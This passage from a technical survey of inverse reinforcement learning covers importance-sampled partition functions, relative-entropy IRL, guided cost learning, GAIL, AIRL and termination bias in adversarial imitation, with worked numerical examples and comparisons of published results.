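Snoswell and colleagues made the inner computation exact for the 2008 path model, whose original algorithm gives only approximate feature expectations when transitions are random. Their method adds up the weights of all paths into a state and of all paths out of it, then multiplies the two sums to find how often the model's paths pass through that state. With discounting and paths of different lengths, this needs a separate backward pass for every length, so the computation grows with the square of the longest length L. They made it grow only in proportion to L by adding a dummy state with no reward, where shorter paths stay until step L, so that all paths have the same length and one backward pass is enough. On an 8-by-8 version of FrozenLake, the slippery grid, this made learning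 about 100 times faster.

On the 4-by-4 grid, Snoswell and colleagues measured how much value the optimal policy for the learned reward loses under the true reward, summed over states. The loss was 55 with exact gradients, 634 with the 2008 algorithm and 597 with a revised version from 2010. More demonstrations did not bring the exact method's loss to zero, because even the optimal policy slips and fails in about 18% of attempts. When they kept only the successful attempts, the loss fell to zero. This is consistent with the path model treating chance events as choices, an error that exact gradients cannot correct.

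Training on the Porto taxi data took about eight hours on a 24-core machine. This was feasible because each turn leads to one known segment, so a round needs only about 595,000 multiplications.

Continuous problems have no such list of turns, and a better method cannot always avoid the rapid growth in the number of states. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, in the worst case, the work needed to compute an ordinary value function to within ε grows at least as fast as (1/((1−γ)ε))^(2m+n), for m continuous state variables and n continuous action variables. A robot arm with three joints has six state variables (an angle and a speed for each joint) and three action variables (the motor forces). The exponent is then 15, so halving the error can multiply the work by about 33,000. The nested loop would have to repeat that work every time the weights change.

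## 2011 to 2016: estimating the partition function from samples

The nested loop needs a list of states and the transition probabilities between them. Neither is available for a robot arm, because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously and nobody has a reliable formula for what happens when a plate in its gripper touches a dish rack. But an engineer can run the robot and record the paths it takes, and between 2011 and 2016 researchers worked out how to estimate the gradient from those recordings.

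Most of this work uses the 2008 path formula, P(ζ) = exp(r(ζ))/Z, where r(ζ) is the total reward of path ζ and Z is now an integral over all paths. The gradient is the difference between two averages of ∂r(ζ)/∂θ, one computed directly from the demonstrations and the other taken over paths drawn from P. Finding a policy that produces paths from P is the inner problem again.

### Weighting paths from another distribution

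Importance sampling draws the paths from a different distribution q, whose density is known, and corrects the averages with weights. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

Z = ∫ q(ζ) [exp(r(ζ))/q(ζ)] dζ = E_q[w(ζ)], with w(ζ) = exp(r(ζ))/q(ζ).

The same step works for the average of any quantity f, and dividing by the sum of the weights removes the unknown Z. As Gleave and Toyer show, M sampled paths then give

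E_P[f] ≈ Σ wⱼ f(ζⱼ) / Σ wⱼ.

Setting f to ∂r/∂θ gives the missing half of the gradient.

The estimate can be very poor if q differs much from P. Suppose that an arm makes 20 moves, each either towards its target or away from it, and that each move away costs 2 units of reward. Under the model, a move goes away from the target with probability 0.119, so a path has 2.4 such moves on average. Let q choose every move by tossing a coin. Five fairly typical draws from q might look like this:

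| Moves away from the target | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 7 | 97.9% |
| 9 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 11 | 0.03% |
| 13 | 0.0006% |

The weighted average is 7.04 moves away, almost exactly the figure for the best path. If that path had contained 5 moves away, the estimate would have been 5.00. The estimate therefore varies a lot from one sample to the next, and it is nearly always too high because only about one coin-toss path in 5,000 has two or fewer moves away.

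A common check is the effective sample size, 1/Σw̄ⱼ², where w̄ⱼ is each path's share of the weight. Here it is 1.04 out of 5, which correctly indicates a problem. But Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that it depends only on the weights and can be high even when the samples are bad. If all five paths had 10 moves away, their weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be 5, the maximum, but the estimate would be 10.

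Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) samples under fairly general conditions, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence E_P[log(P/q)]. In the example, this is about 700 paths. D grows in proportion to path length, so with 100 moves instead of 20 the number rises to about 170 trillion. Judged by variance, the number needed is even larger. For M paths of 20 moves, the variance of the estimate of Z is about 9,400 Z²/M, so 9,400 paths would still leave a standard error as large as Z. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference between the two sample sizes to rare, very large weights, which dominate the variance but have less influence on an average of logarithms such as D.

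### Relative entropy and a fixed sampling policy

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy, whose paths have distribution Q. They look for the path distribution closest to Q, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose average features lie within tolerances εᵢ of the demonstrated ones. The Lagrangian steps give

P(ζ) = Q(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

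g(θ) = log Z(θ) − θ·f̃ + Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|,

where f(ζ) again holds the path's feature counts and f̃ the demonstrated averages. The last term is the ℓ₁ penalty that Dudík and Schapire derived from such tolerances.

This form has a practical advantage. The probability of a path under Q is the product of its transition probabilities and the baseline policy's action probabilities, U(ζ). If the engineer samples with another policy, whose action probabilities multiply to π(ζ), the same transition probabilities appear in the density of the samples and cancel:

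w(ζ) = [U(ζ)/π(ζ)] exp(θ·f(ζ)).

Nobody needs to know the dynamics, only the features of each recorded path and the two policies.

Boularias and colleagues tested the relative-entropy method with ten demonstrations per task. On a racetrack with 5,100 states, it learned a reward close to the true one, as did the maximum-entropy method with a learned model of the dynamics. The researchers made that model easier to learn by supplying the list of possible next states, which left only the success probabilities to estimate. On a 50-by-50 grid where moves failed 30% of the time, ten paths from a uniformly random policy were enough for the relative-entropy method, while the model-based method failed to recover the reward at the goal because its learned model was inaccurate. The third task was a children's game of swinging a ball on a string into a cup. With 290 features and 1,000 sampled paths, the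 learned reward led to a policy that always caught the ball.

These are good results for so few samples, but all three tests judged the reward mainly by the policy it produced, and a policy can be good even if the reward weights are only roughly right. Sampling from the baseline policy also has a built-in weakness. The samples all have equal weight at θ = 0, but P moves away from them as θ moves away from zero. In the example with 20 moves, a penalty of 2 put 98% of the weight on one path. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) samples near the demonstrations instead. This gives more useful paths, but the sampling distribution still stays fixed as θ changes.

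### Replacing the integral with a Gaussian one

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided sampling altogether. They approximated the total reward near each demonstration by a quadratic function of the actions, which turns Z into a Gaussian integral with a known formula. For a single action u, with r′ and r″ the first and second derivatives of the reward there, the result is

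log P(u) ≈ r′²/(2r″) + ½ log(−r″) − ½ log(2π).

Since r″ is negative at a peak, the first term penalises rewards under which the demonstrator could have done better by adjusting the action slightly. The second term favours rewards with sharp peaks. With many actions, r′ becomes a vector and r″ a matrix.

For example, suppose a driver aims for the centre of a lane and the reward is −θu², where u is the distance from the centre in metres. Then log P(u) is −θu² + ½ log θ plus a constant, which is highest at θ = 1/(2u²). A driver who is typically 0.1 metres off gets a weight θ of 50, and one who is 0.2 metres off gets 12.5. The approximation is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

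The approximation ignores every alternative far from the demonstration. Levine and Koltun see this as an advantage, because a skilled driver may take every turn perfectly while following a poor route. In a navigation task with only locally optimal demonstrations, their method found the correct policy, while a grid-based maximum-entropy method did not, however many examples it had. The disadvantage is that the method learns nothing from a driver's decision to reject a poor route.

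The computation grows with the cube of the path length, or in proportion to the length if the dynamics are linearised. It was manageable for simulated arms with up to eight joints, while the grid method was intractable beyond two. Levine and Koltun also learned three driving styles from sixteen 13-second human demonstrations. The learned aggressive style averaged 158.1 km/h, close to the human driver's 158.2, but the learned tailgating style averaged 97.5 km/h, compared with the human driver's 115.3. The method handles continuous states but requires smooth features and known, deterministic dynamics.

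### Guided cost learning

The best sampling distribution q for estimating Z is P itself, because every importance weight then equals Z and a single path gives the exact answer. But P changes with the reward weights, so no fixed q can be optimal throughout the search. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore trained q along with the reward.

The distance from q to P satisfies

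KL(q‖P) = log Z − (E_q[r(ζ)] + H(q)),

where H(q) is the entropy of the paths. Maximising reward plus entropy therefore brings q closer to P. This is the inner problem once more, but the search does not have to finish, because the importance weights correct for the remaining difference. In the example, suppose that training has lowered q's chance of a move away from 0.5 to 0.2, when the correct value is 0.119. For paths of 100 moves, the required number of samples falls from about 170 trillion to about ten.

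Finn and colleagues' algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the robot with the current controller and record a few paths.
2. Add them to all the earlier samples.
3. Update the reward by gradient steps, using the weighted samples and the demonstrations.
4. Improve the controller under the new reward plus entropy, without letting it change too much at once.

The controller draws motor forces from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the robot's state, with different coefficients at each time step. The algorithm improves the controller by fitting a linear model of the dynamics to the latest paths and applying the linear-quadratic solution. The limit on each change keeps the controller close to the paths for which that model is valid. Since the samples come from many successive controllers, the weights use the average of the controllers' densities as q.

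The samples must also include the demonstrations. When Finn and colleagues left them out of small batches, the objective often became unbounded. None of the five coin-toss paths, for example, has fewer than 7 moves away, while the demonstrations average 2.4. Each further unit of penalty therefore lowers the estimated log Z by at least 7 but lowers the demonstrations' reward by only 2.4, so the estimated dual objective falls without limit. Once the sum includes the demonstrations, the estimate of log Z cannot fall faster than their reward. The demonstrations' density is unknown, so Finn and colleagues approximate it by fitting a Gaussian to them.

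A test on a simulated point mass, with 40 demonstrations from known distributions, showed that both the weights and the entropy term matter. Without the weights, the learned paths varied too much, and without the entropy term they did not vary at all. Summed over 100 time steps, the full method's divergence from the true distribution was 273, or 231 if it used the true density of the demonstrations. The required sample size grows with the exponential of the divergence, so even 231 is not small, although Finn and colleagues consider the result close.

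#### Two extra penalties

The reward was a neural network with thousands of parameters, and penalising the size of the parameters was not enough to stop it overfitting. Finn and colleagues added two more penalties. The first is on the squared change in the reward's slope from one time step to the next, which keeps the reward smooth along a path. The second is meant to make the reward rise steadily during a demonstration, but as printed it penalises only a fall of more than 1 per step, so it is weaker than described.

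In simulated tests, the smoothness penalty helped in all four settings and the second penalty helped in three. Without the smoothness penalty, a robot arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. Both penalties add assumptions that do not follow from maximum entropy. The second suits tasks such as reaching a target but would be wrong for a task that requires a detour through less rewarding states. Gleave and Toyer likewise describe the penalties and the form of the network as particularly suited to goal-reaching tasks.

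#### Simulated and real robots

The simulated tasks were steering around obstacles in a plane, reaching with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on a known reward. Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with the methods of Boularias and colleagues and Kalakrishnan and colleagues, after extending both to neural-network rewards. Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks. The older methods rarely improved with more samples, because all their samples came from the same distribution.

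The real robot was a PR2, a research machine with two arms. Its two tasks were to place a plate in a slot of a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another, which it located by camera. People demonstrated both tasks by guiding the arm by hand. When the researchers wrote their own reward for the plate task, the robot moved so forcefully that it cracked a plate.

| Task and reward | Relative entropy | Guided cost learning, its own policy | Guided cost learning, new policy for the learned reward |
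|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | – |

The pouring figures are the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup. Guided cost learning needed 90 sampled paths for the dish and 75 and 130 for two positions of the cup. The relative-entropy method had 100 for the dish and 150 for each cup position. The comparison strongly supports adapting the sampler.

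The drop from 84.7% to 34% is less encouraging. The first figure is for the policy that the algorithm trained along with the reward, and the second is for a policy trained afterwards on the finished reward. Finn and colleagues explain that on complex tasks the learned reward tends to fit only near the sampled paths, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward. That is sensible if the goal is only to get a robot to pour almonds, but the usual purpose of inverse reinforcement learning is to recover the reward.

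### Random transitions and finite samples

Like the 2008 formula, these methods assume deterministic dynamics, and they make the same risk-seeking error when transitions are random. Cancelling the transition probabilities does not correct this error. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) shows that guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of adversarial training. It argues in a footnote that its analysis largely carries over to random dynamics because the transition probabilities do not depend on θ. They do not, but the causal likelihood also contains, at each step, the difference between the expected soft value of the next state and the soft value of the state that followed. These differences do depend on θ, and computing them requires the soft value function, which sampling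 was supposed to make unnecessary.

The normalised estimate is also biased, because it is a ratio of two random sums. With a single sample, the weight cancels and the estimate's expected value is the average under q, which in the coin-toss example is 10 moves away instead of 2.4. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M, so in a large sample it is much smaller than the random error. But a bias that is always in the same direction does not average out over many gradient steps, as random errors tend to. The estimate of log Z is too low on average because the logarithm is concave.

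*BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) shows that the bias is at most 12κ/M for quantities between −1 and 1, where κ is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. In the example κ is about 9,400, so the bound isn't useful until M exceeds 100,000. To reduce the bias, the method processes the samples in batches. It picks one sample from each batch with probability proportional to its weight, carries it into the next batch, and averages the later batches' estimates. The bias then falls exponentially with the number of batches discarded at the start. This adds almost nothing to the running time when most of that time is spent simulating the paths.

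Importance sampling is still used to estimate Z. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and estimates Z with paths from the current policy. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) lists estimating Z among the key challenges.

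## 2016 to 2018: reward regularisers and adversarial training

On the pouring task, guided cost learning's policy was much more useful than its reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, went further and looked for the policy directly. Their argument starts from a penalty on the reward function. Researchers use the word "regularised" for this penalty and for two other things:

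- Entropy regularisation is the causal entropy in the policy's objective, which creates the soft value function.
- A weight penalty, such as the ℓ₁ penalty, is a function of the parameters θ.
- A reward regulariser ψ is a convex function of the whole table of rewards r(s,a). Two neural networks with different weights but the same rewards have the same ψ.

Ho and Ermon let the reward be any function of state and action, and add ψ to the dual objective. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, the problem is to minimise over r

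ψ(r) + E[V(s₀)] − Σ ρᴱ(s,a) r(s,a),

where ρᴱ is the expert's occupancy measure.

Without the regulariser ψ, every state-action pair has its own weight, so matching the features means copying ρᴱ exactly. With few demonstrations this overfits, as does using a separate feature for every road segment. Fifty trips of 50 turns cover at most 2,500 of the 900,000 actions in Pittsburgh's road network, and a policy that copies them exactly never takes any of the others.

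### The convex conjugate

The effect of ψ depends on its convex conjugate, which is defined for any table x of the same size as r:

ψ*(x) = max over r of [Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) − ψ(r)].

The expected soft value E[V(s₀)] is the largest attainable value of H(ρ) + Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a) over occupancy measures ρ. The problem is therefore to minimise over r, and maximise over ρ, the function

L(r,ρ) = H(ρ) + Σ (ρ − ρᴱ) r + ψ(r).

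L is convex in r and concave in ρ, and the set of occupancy measures is convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions a minimax theorem says that the order of the two operations does not matter. For a fixed ρ, the smallest value of Σ (ρ − ρᴱ) r + ψ(r) is −ψ*(ρᴱ − ρ), by the definition of the conjugate. What remains is to maximise over policies

H(π) − ψ*(ρᴱ − ρ_π).

The reward has dropped out, and ψ* measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the expert's.

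It remains to check that this policy is the one that the learned reward would produce. Let r̃ solve the original problem, let ρ̃ solve the new one, and let v be their common value. Then

L(r̃,ρ̃) ≤ max over ρ of L(r̃,ρ) = v = min over r of L(r,ρ̃) ≤ L(r̃,ρ̃),

so all of these are equal. The pair is a saddle point, and ρ̃ maximises reward plus entropy under r̃. Causal entropy is strictly concave in ρ, so no other occupancy measure does. The policy from the new problem is therefore the soft-optimal policy for r̃.

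A squared penalty, ψ(r) = (α/2) Σ r(s,a)², is easy to work out by hand. Each entry of the table contributes x·r − αr²/2, which is largest at r = x/α, so

ψ*(x) = Σ x(s,a)² / (2α).

The policy now maximises entropy minus a squared distance between occupancy measures, and the learned reward is the remaining mismatch divided by α.

In the example of the driver who never uses the risky shortcut, each of the two routes can have its own reward. If the learned policy takes the shortcut with probability p, the rewards are p/α for the safe route and −p/α for the shortcut. The policy is soft-optimal for these rewards when log((1−p)/p) = 2p/α. A weaker penalty (smaller α) brings the policy closer to the driver's behaviour but makes the rewards larger. With α = 0.1, p is 10.6% and the rewards are 1.06 and −1.06. With α = 0.01, p is 2.0% and the rewards are 1.96 and −1.96.

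Other choices of ψ reproduce older methods. If ψ is zero for rewards θ·φ with θ of length at most 1, and infinite for all others, then ψ* is ‖μ(π) − μᴱ‖, the distance between feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng used. This choice works in large problems, but as Ho and Ermon note, the policy may not resemble the expert's if no reward in the permitted class explains the expert's behaviour.

### From a penalty to a classifier

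Ho and Ermon wanted a distance that is zero only for an exact match but that also works with samples. They chose

ψ(r) = Σ ρᴱ(s,a) [r(s,a) − log(1 − exp(−r(s,a)))]

for positive rewards, and infinity otherwise. The penalty on each action that the expert took is smallest at r = log 2 and rises steeply as r approaches zero. Actions that the expert never took carry no penalty.

In the conjugate, the terms ρᴱ·r cancel, which leaves

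ψ*(ρᴱ − ρ_π) = max over r of Σ [ρᴱ log(1 − exp(−r)) − ρ_π r].

Substituting r = −log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1, gives

max over D of Σ [ρᴱ log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)].

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. (Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that it came from the learner.) The best classifier is D = ρᴱ/(ρᴱ + ρ_π), and with it the expression equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of both measures from their average.

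For example, suppose a driver takes the shortcut on 10% of trips and the learner on 50%. The best classifier gives D = 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 for the safe route and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for the shortcut. The rewards −log(1 − D) are then 1.03 and 0.18, so the learner should take the safe route more often.

### The algorithm and its results

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, uses neural networks for the policy and for D, and repeats three steps:

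1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Take a gradient step on D to separate these from the expert's states and actions more accurately.
3. Give each recorded action the reward −log(1 − D) and take one reinforcement-learning step, with a limit on how much the policy can change.

The choice of ψ determines only how the distance between the policy and the expert is measured. No formula gives the policy that minimises this distance, so finding it still takes iterative reinforcement learning. Updating the reward after every policy update saves computation compared with the nested loop. Even so, most of the locomotion tasks took 500 rounds of 50,000 environment steps each, or 25 million steps, and a simulated humanoid took 75 million. According to Ho and Ermon, this was comparable to training the expert from the true reward.

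Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on known rewards. They compared it with behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning, and with two methods that match features. The table gives average scores with the fewest demonstrations tested.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
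|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (4) | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Hopper (4) | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Ant (4) | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (80) | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Reacher (4) | −4.1 | −11.0 | – | −67.2 |

GAIL did far better than cloning on the four running tasks, but on Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, it scored below the −43.2 of a random policy. A small entropy bonus raised its score to −32.4, still worse than cloning. In Ho and Ermon's figures for three easy classic tasks, feature matching was slightly ahead of GAIL in a few cases, although they write that GAIL always beat the other methods.

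GAIL's advantage over cloning also depends on how the researchers prepared the data. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), who used the same set-up in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, explain that it keeps one step in every 20 to make imitation harder. They add that cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on full trajectories.

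There is nevertheless a good theoretical reason to compare occupancy measures. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake can reach states the expert never visited, where it is likely to make more mistakes. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) bounds the resulting loss of value for rewards between −1 and 1. An average error of ε in the action probabilities can reduce the value by up to ε/(1−γ)², while an error of ε in the normalised occupancy measure can reduce it by at most ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 these are 10,000ε and 100ε. The two errors are different quantities, so the bounds do not prove that GAIL needs less data. The guarantee also weakens when several agents interact. Bergerault and colleagues show that even an exact match can leave a policy exploitable, because demonstrations may not show how the experts would respond to an opponent who deviates.

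### The reward disappears when imitation succeeds

When the learner in the two-route example reaches the driver's 90–10 split, D is 0.5 and the reward is log 2, or 0.69, for both routes. Training a new policy on this final reward would not teach it to prefer either route. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

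This is consistent with the saddle-point argument, in which the policy is soft-optimal for the learned reward. The difference in reward is always λ times the difference in log probability, where λ is the weight on causal entropy. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in every task except Reacher. With λ = 1, as in the original derivation, the rewards in the example settle at 0.87 and 0.25, but the policy takes the shortcut on 35% of trips instead of 10%. With λ = 0.001, the policy matches the expert almost exactly, but the rewards differ by only 0.002, which an error in the neural network could easily hide. GAIL therefore cannot both match the expert closely and learn a clear reward.

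### Generative adversarial networks

GAIL takes its name from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. These consist of a generator, which produces samples such as images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. In GAIL, the policy is the generator.

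In their second 2016 paper, Finn and colleagues showed how to keep the reward. The best discriminator between demonstrated and generated paths is p/(p + q), where p is the density of the demonstrations and q that of the generator. An image generator's density is usually unknown, so a network has to learn the whole ratio. A policy's density is known, so only p needs a model. Using the 2008 path formula for p gives

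D(ζ) = [exp(r(ζ))/Z] / [exp(r(ζ))/Z + q(ζ)].

Training this discriminator turns out to be the same as guided cost learning. Setting the derivative of its classification loss with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E[exp(r(ζ)) / (½ exp(r(ζ))/Z + ½ q(ζ))],

where half of the paths are demonstrations and half come from the policy. This is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. With this Z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward parameters is the maximum-entropy gradient. If the generator's reward is log D − log(1 − D), it equals r(ζ) − log Z − log q(ζ), so the generator maximises reward plus entropy. D is still ½ at the optimum, but that now requires exp(r(ζ))/Z to equal q(ζ), so the reward survives.

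The equivalence was theoretical. In the first experiments, Fu and colleagues found the method ineffective on every benchmark except the simplest, a pendulum. They report that a discriminator that takes whole paths as input easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues instead applied the same idea to single steps, in a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL. Its discriminator is

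D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned score and π is the current policy. The policy's reward is

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s),

so each policy step works on the soft problem again, with f as the reward. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains, this is not the exact classifier for a single transition, which would have to account for every history that could lead to it. The justification is that it has suitable gradients for the reward and the policy.

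If training reaches the optimum, π equals the expert's policy and D is ½, so f = log πᴱ(a|s). In the two-route example, f is −0.105 for the safe route and −2.303 for the shortcut. Unlike GAIL's reward, this score reflects the driver's preference, but it contains only the driver's action probabilities, which cloning also estimates. log πᴱ also equals the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which mixes immediate reward with the value of what follows. If road works close the safe route, its score does not change, because it was learned on the old road network.

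To separate the two, AIRL restricts f to the form

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h are potential shaping. In the discounted sum along a path they cancel except at the start, so they do not affect which behaviour is best. With deterministic transitions and a true reward that depends only on the state, the soft Bellman equation gives

log πᴱ(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s),

and g = r with h = V is a perfect fit. Further conditions are necessary to rule out other fits.

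Random transitions cause a more basic problem. The shortcut can end at the goal or in an accident, and log πᴱ is the same either way because the driver made the same choice. But h(s′) generally differs, so f may be unable to equal log πᴱ. The lecture note describes a later variant that replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the transitions.

#### Transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where only one state had a reward. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward that led to a policy only slightly better than random under new transition probabilities.

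They then learned rewards in one simulated environment and used them to train new policies in another. In a maze, the path around a wall was on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. In the other test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The table compares scores on these tests with scores on ordinary imitation tasks, for which each method had 50 demonstrations.

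| Method | Ant, unchanged | Half-cheetah, unchanged | Ant with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-path discriminator | 461 | −671 | −45 |
| GAIL | 1,359 | 1,643 | −59 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 1,239 | 1,840 | – |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 1,089 | 892 | 130 |
| Training on the true reward | 1,538 | 1,811 | 316 |

With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn round and crawl on its two remaining legs, while the other methods did not move it forward. This is good evidence that a reward can transfer when a copied policy cannot. However, the ant's score of 130 against 316 is too low to call "near-optimal", as Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behaviour in general. GAIL also had a harder task, since its old policy had to control the new body without further training. Restricting the reward to states helps transfer but can make ordinary imitation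 worse, as the half-cheetah scores suggest.

### Termination bias

Kostrikov and colleagues found that the sign of the reward can matter more than what the discriminator has learned. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so if an episode ends at the goal and later steps count as zero reward, the agent collects more reward by staying away from the goal.

Their example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner returns from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. Comparing the share of each action in the two routes gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back. The natural-log rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the route with the loop, so reinforcement learning would favour the loop.

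Ho and Ermon's theory does not have this flaw, because its trajectories never end. After reaching the goal, the agent stays in an absorbing state, which is part of the occupancy measure and so has its own learned reward. The expert reaches that state sooner and spends more discounted time in it. When the absorbing state is included and all visits are discounted, the expert's route earns 70.0 and the loop earns 69.0.

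A common alternative, log D, has the opposite bias. It is always negative, so it encourages the agent to end the episode as soon as possible. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training because the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's actions from the expert's. An agent that should stay upright may therefore learn to fall over to end the episode.

A positive bias can also make a method look better than it is. On the Hopper task, where an episode ends if the robot falls, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the demonstrations. It still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning. Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that GAIL has learned a useful reward.

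Kostrikov and colleagues correct the problem by adding an indicator for the absorbing state, so that the discriminator learns a reward for it. They tested this with 600 human demonstrations on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block quickly. The corrected method soon learned to imitate, while GAIL's usual reward failed completely without the correction. For comparing algorithms, Gleave and Toyer recommend the simpler precaution of giving every episode the same length.

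Kostrikov and colleagues also reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of ten on average by reusing data from earlier policies. Strictly, the old data should have importance weights, but the researchers left them out because the weights are hard to estimate, and reported that the method worked well without them.

### Stability and recent comparisons

Adversarial training can also be unstable, because each update of the discriminator changes the reward the policy learns from. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points to the shape of GAIL's reward, which rises from 2.3 at D = 0.9 to 6.9 at D = 0.999, and describes capping the reward as a remedy. Other remedies make the discriminator less sensitive. Kostrikov and colleagues penalised steep gradients in the discriminator, and *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026)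 mentions a method that limits how much information passes through it. That paper still describes adversarial methods, including AIRL, as prone to unstable learning.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares the reward formulas. With the best discriminator, each formula is a function of ℓ = log(ρᴱ/ρ_π), which is positive for actions the expert takes more often than the learner.

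| Reward | Formula | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + exp(ℓ)) | 0.127 | 0.693 | 2.127 |
| AIRL | ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| log D | −log(1 + exp(−ℓ)) | −2.127 | −0.693 | −0.127 |
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | −ℓ exp(ℓ) | 0.271 | 0 | −14.8 |
| Discovered by search | ½ sigmoid(ℓ)(tanh(ℓ) + 1) | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.865 |

Chirra and colleagues found the last formula by using a language model to generate 200 candidates, combining and changing earlier ones. They judged each candidate by how closely the trained policy matched the expert in a small version of the arcade game Space Invaders. The best candidate scored 12.5% higher than GAIL in that game. Its reward stays between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 for near-random behaviour, whereas GAIL's reward at ℓ = −2 is still 18% of its value at ℓ = 0.

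On simulated robots with fixed episodes of 1,000 steps, AIRL did slightly better than GAIL. On arcade games with episodes of varying length, AIRL did poorly, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to mostly negative rewards that encourage the agent to end the game early. Kostrikov and colleagues had described this termination bias seven years earlier. The forward Kullback–Leibler reward did poorly in both settings. The discovered formula did best on the games and on most measures for the robots, but it does not correspond to any known divergence, so it has no theoretical guarantee.

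Details of the discriminator mattered as much as the formula. GAIL's average score across three arcade games ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 of the expert's, depending on how the researchers regularised the discriminator. The discovered reward beat GAIL under three of the five settings and lost under the other two.

AIRL outperformed GAIL in *ARM-IRL* (2025), where the task was to restore power and communications in a damaged network. GAIL did much worse on the combined problem than on the separate ones, while AIRL, after 150,000 training steps, finished faster than the expert. But the comparison measured episode length, and an always-positive reward encourages long episodes, so termination bias may explain part of the difference.

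The methods are difficult to rank overall. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons of cloning and adversarial imitation under controlled conditions remain limited. Most of the benchmarks also use demonstrations from a single well-trained policy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that neither GAIL nor AIRL is designed for unlabelled demonstrations from people of unequal skill. If half of the recorded drivers choose bad routes, a policy that matches the combined occupancy measure will choose bad routes just as often.

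## From 2021: making the value function the unknown

Most of the methods described so far start with a reward and look for the values that go with it, which means solving the soft Bellman equation or approximating its solution. The reverse direction is easy. If Q(s,a) is given for every state and action, V(s) is log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), and rearranging the definition of Q gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)],

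where the expectation is over next states. A computer evaluates this once per state and action and has no equation to solve.

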